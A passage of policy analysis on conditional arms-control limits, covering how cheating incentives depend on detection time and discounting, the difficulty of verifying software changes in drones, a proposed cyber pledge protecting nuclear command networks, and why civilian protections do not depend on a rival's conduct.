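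Whether a conditional limit works depends on how quickly a rival can detect cheating. Suppose again that F = 3, and that both states promise to hold back but will field the weapon permanently if they catch the other using it. A state that cheats gains 2 a year until its rival finds out, and then both lose 2 a year. If a government values each year's result 10 percent less than the previous year's, cheating pays only if it can stay hidden for about seven years. If the government fears an invasion and values each year only 40 percent as much as the one before, cheating pays even if it stays hidden for just one year.

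Seismographs detect a destructive nuclear test within minutes, but a software change in a drone might stay secret for years. One ambiguous strike could lead a nervous government to drop its limit by mistake, and a president who wants the weapon may accept weak evidence. A condition for dropping the limit is harder still to write when there are several rivals, because a breach by Russia could release the United States from a limit that China was keeping.

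Péczeli suggests a similar arrangement for cyber operations. The nuclear powers would promise not to attack one another's nuclear command networks, and the threat of a response in kind would discourage cheating. But a response in kind would itself be the kind of attack the promise is meant to prevent.

Rules that protect civilians also should not depend on a rival's conduct. The law of armed conflict does not let an army attack civilians even if its enemy does. A state could reasonably make a ban on drones that hunt tanks conditional on its rival's conduct, but it would still have to distinguish tanks from ambulances whatever the rival did.
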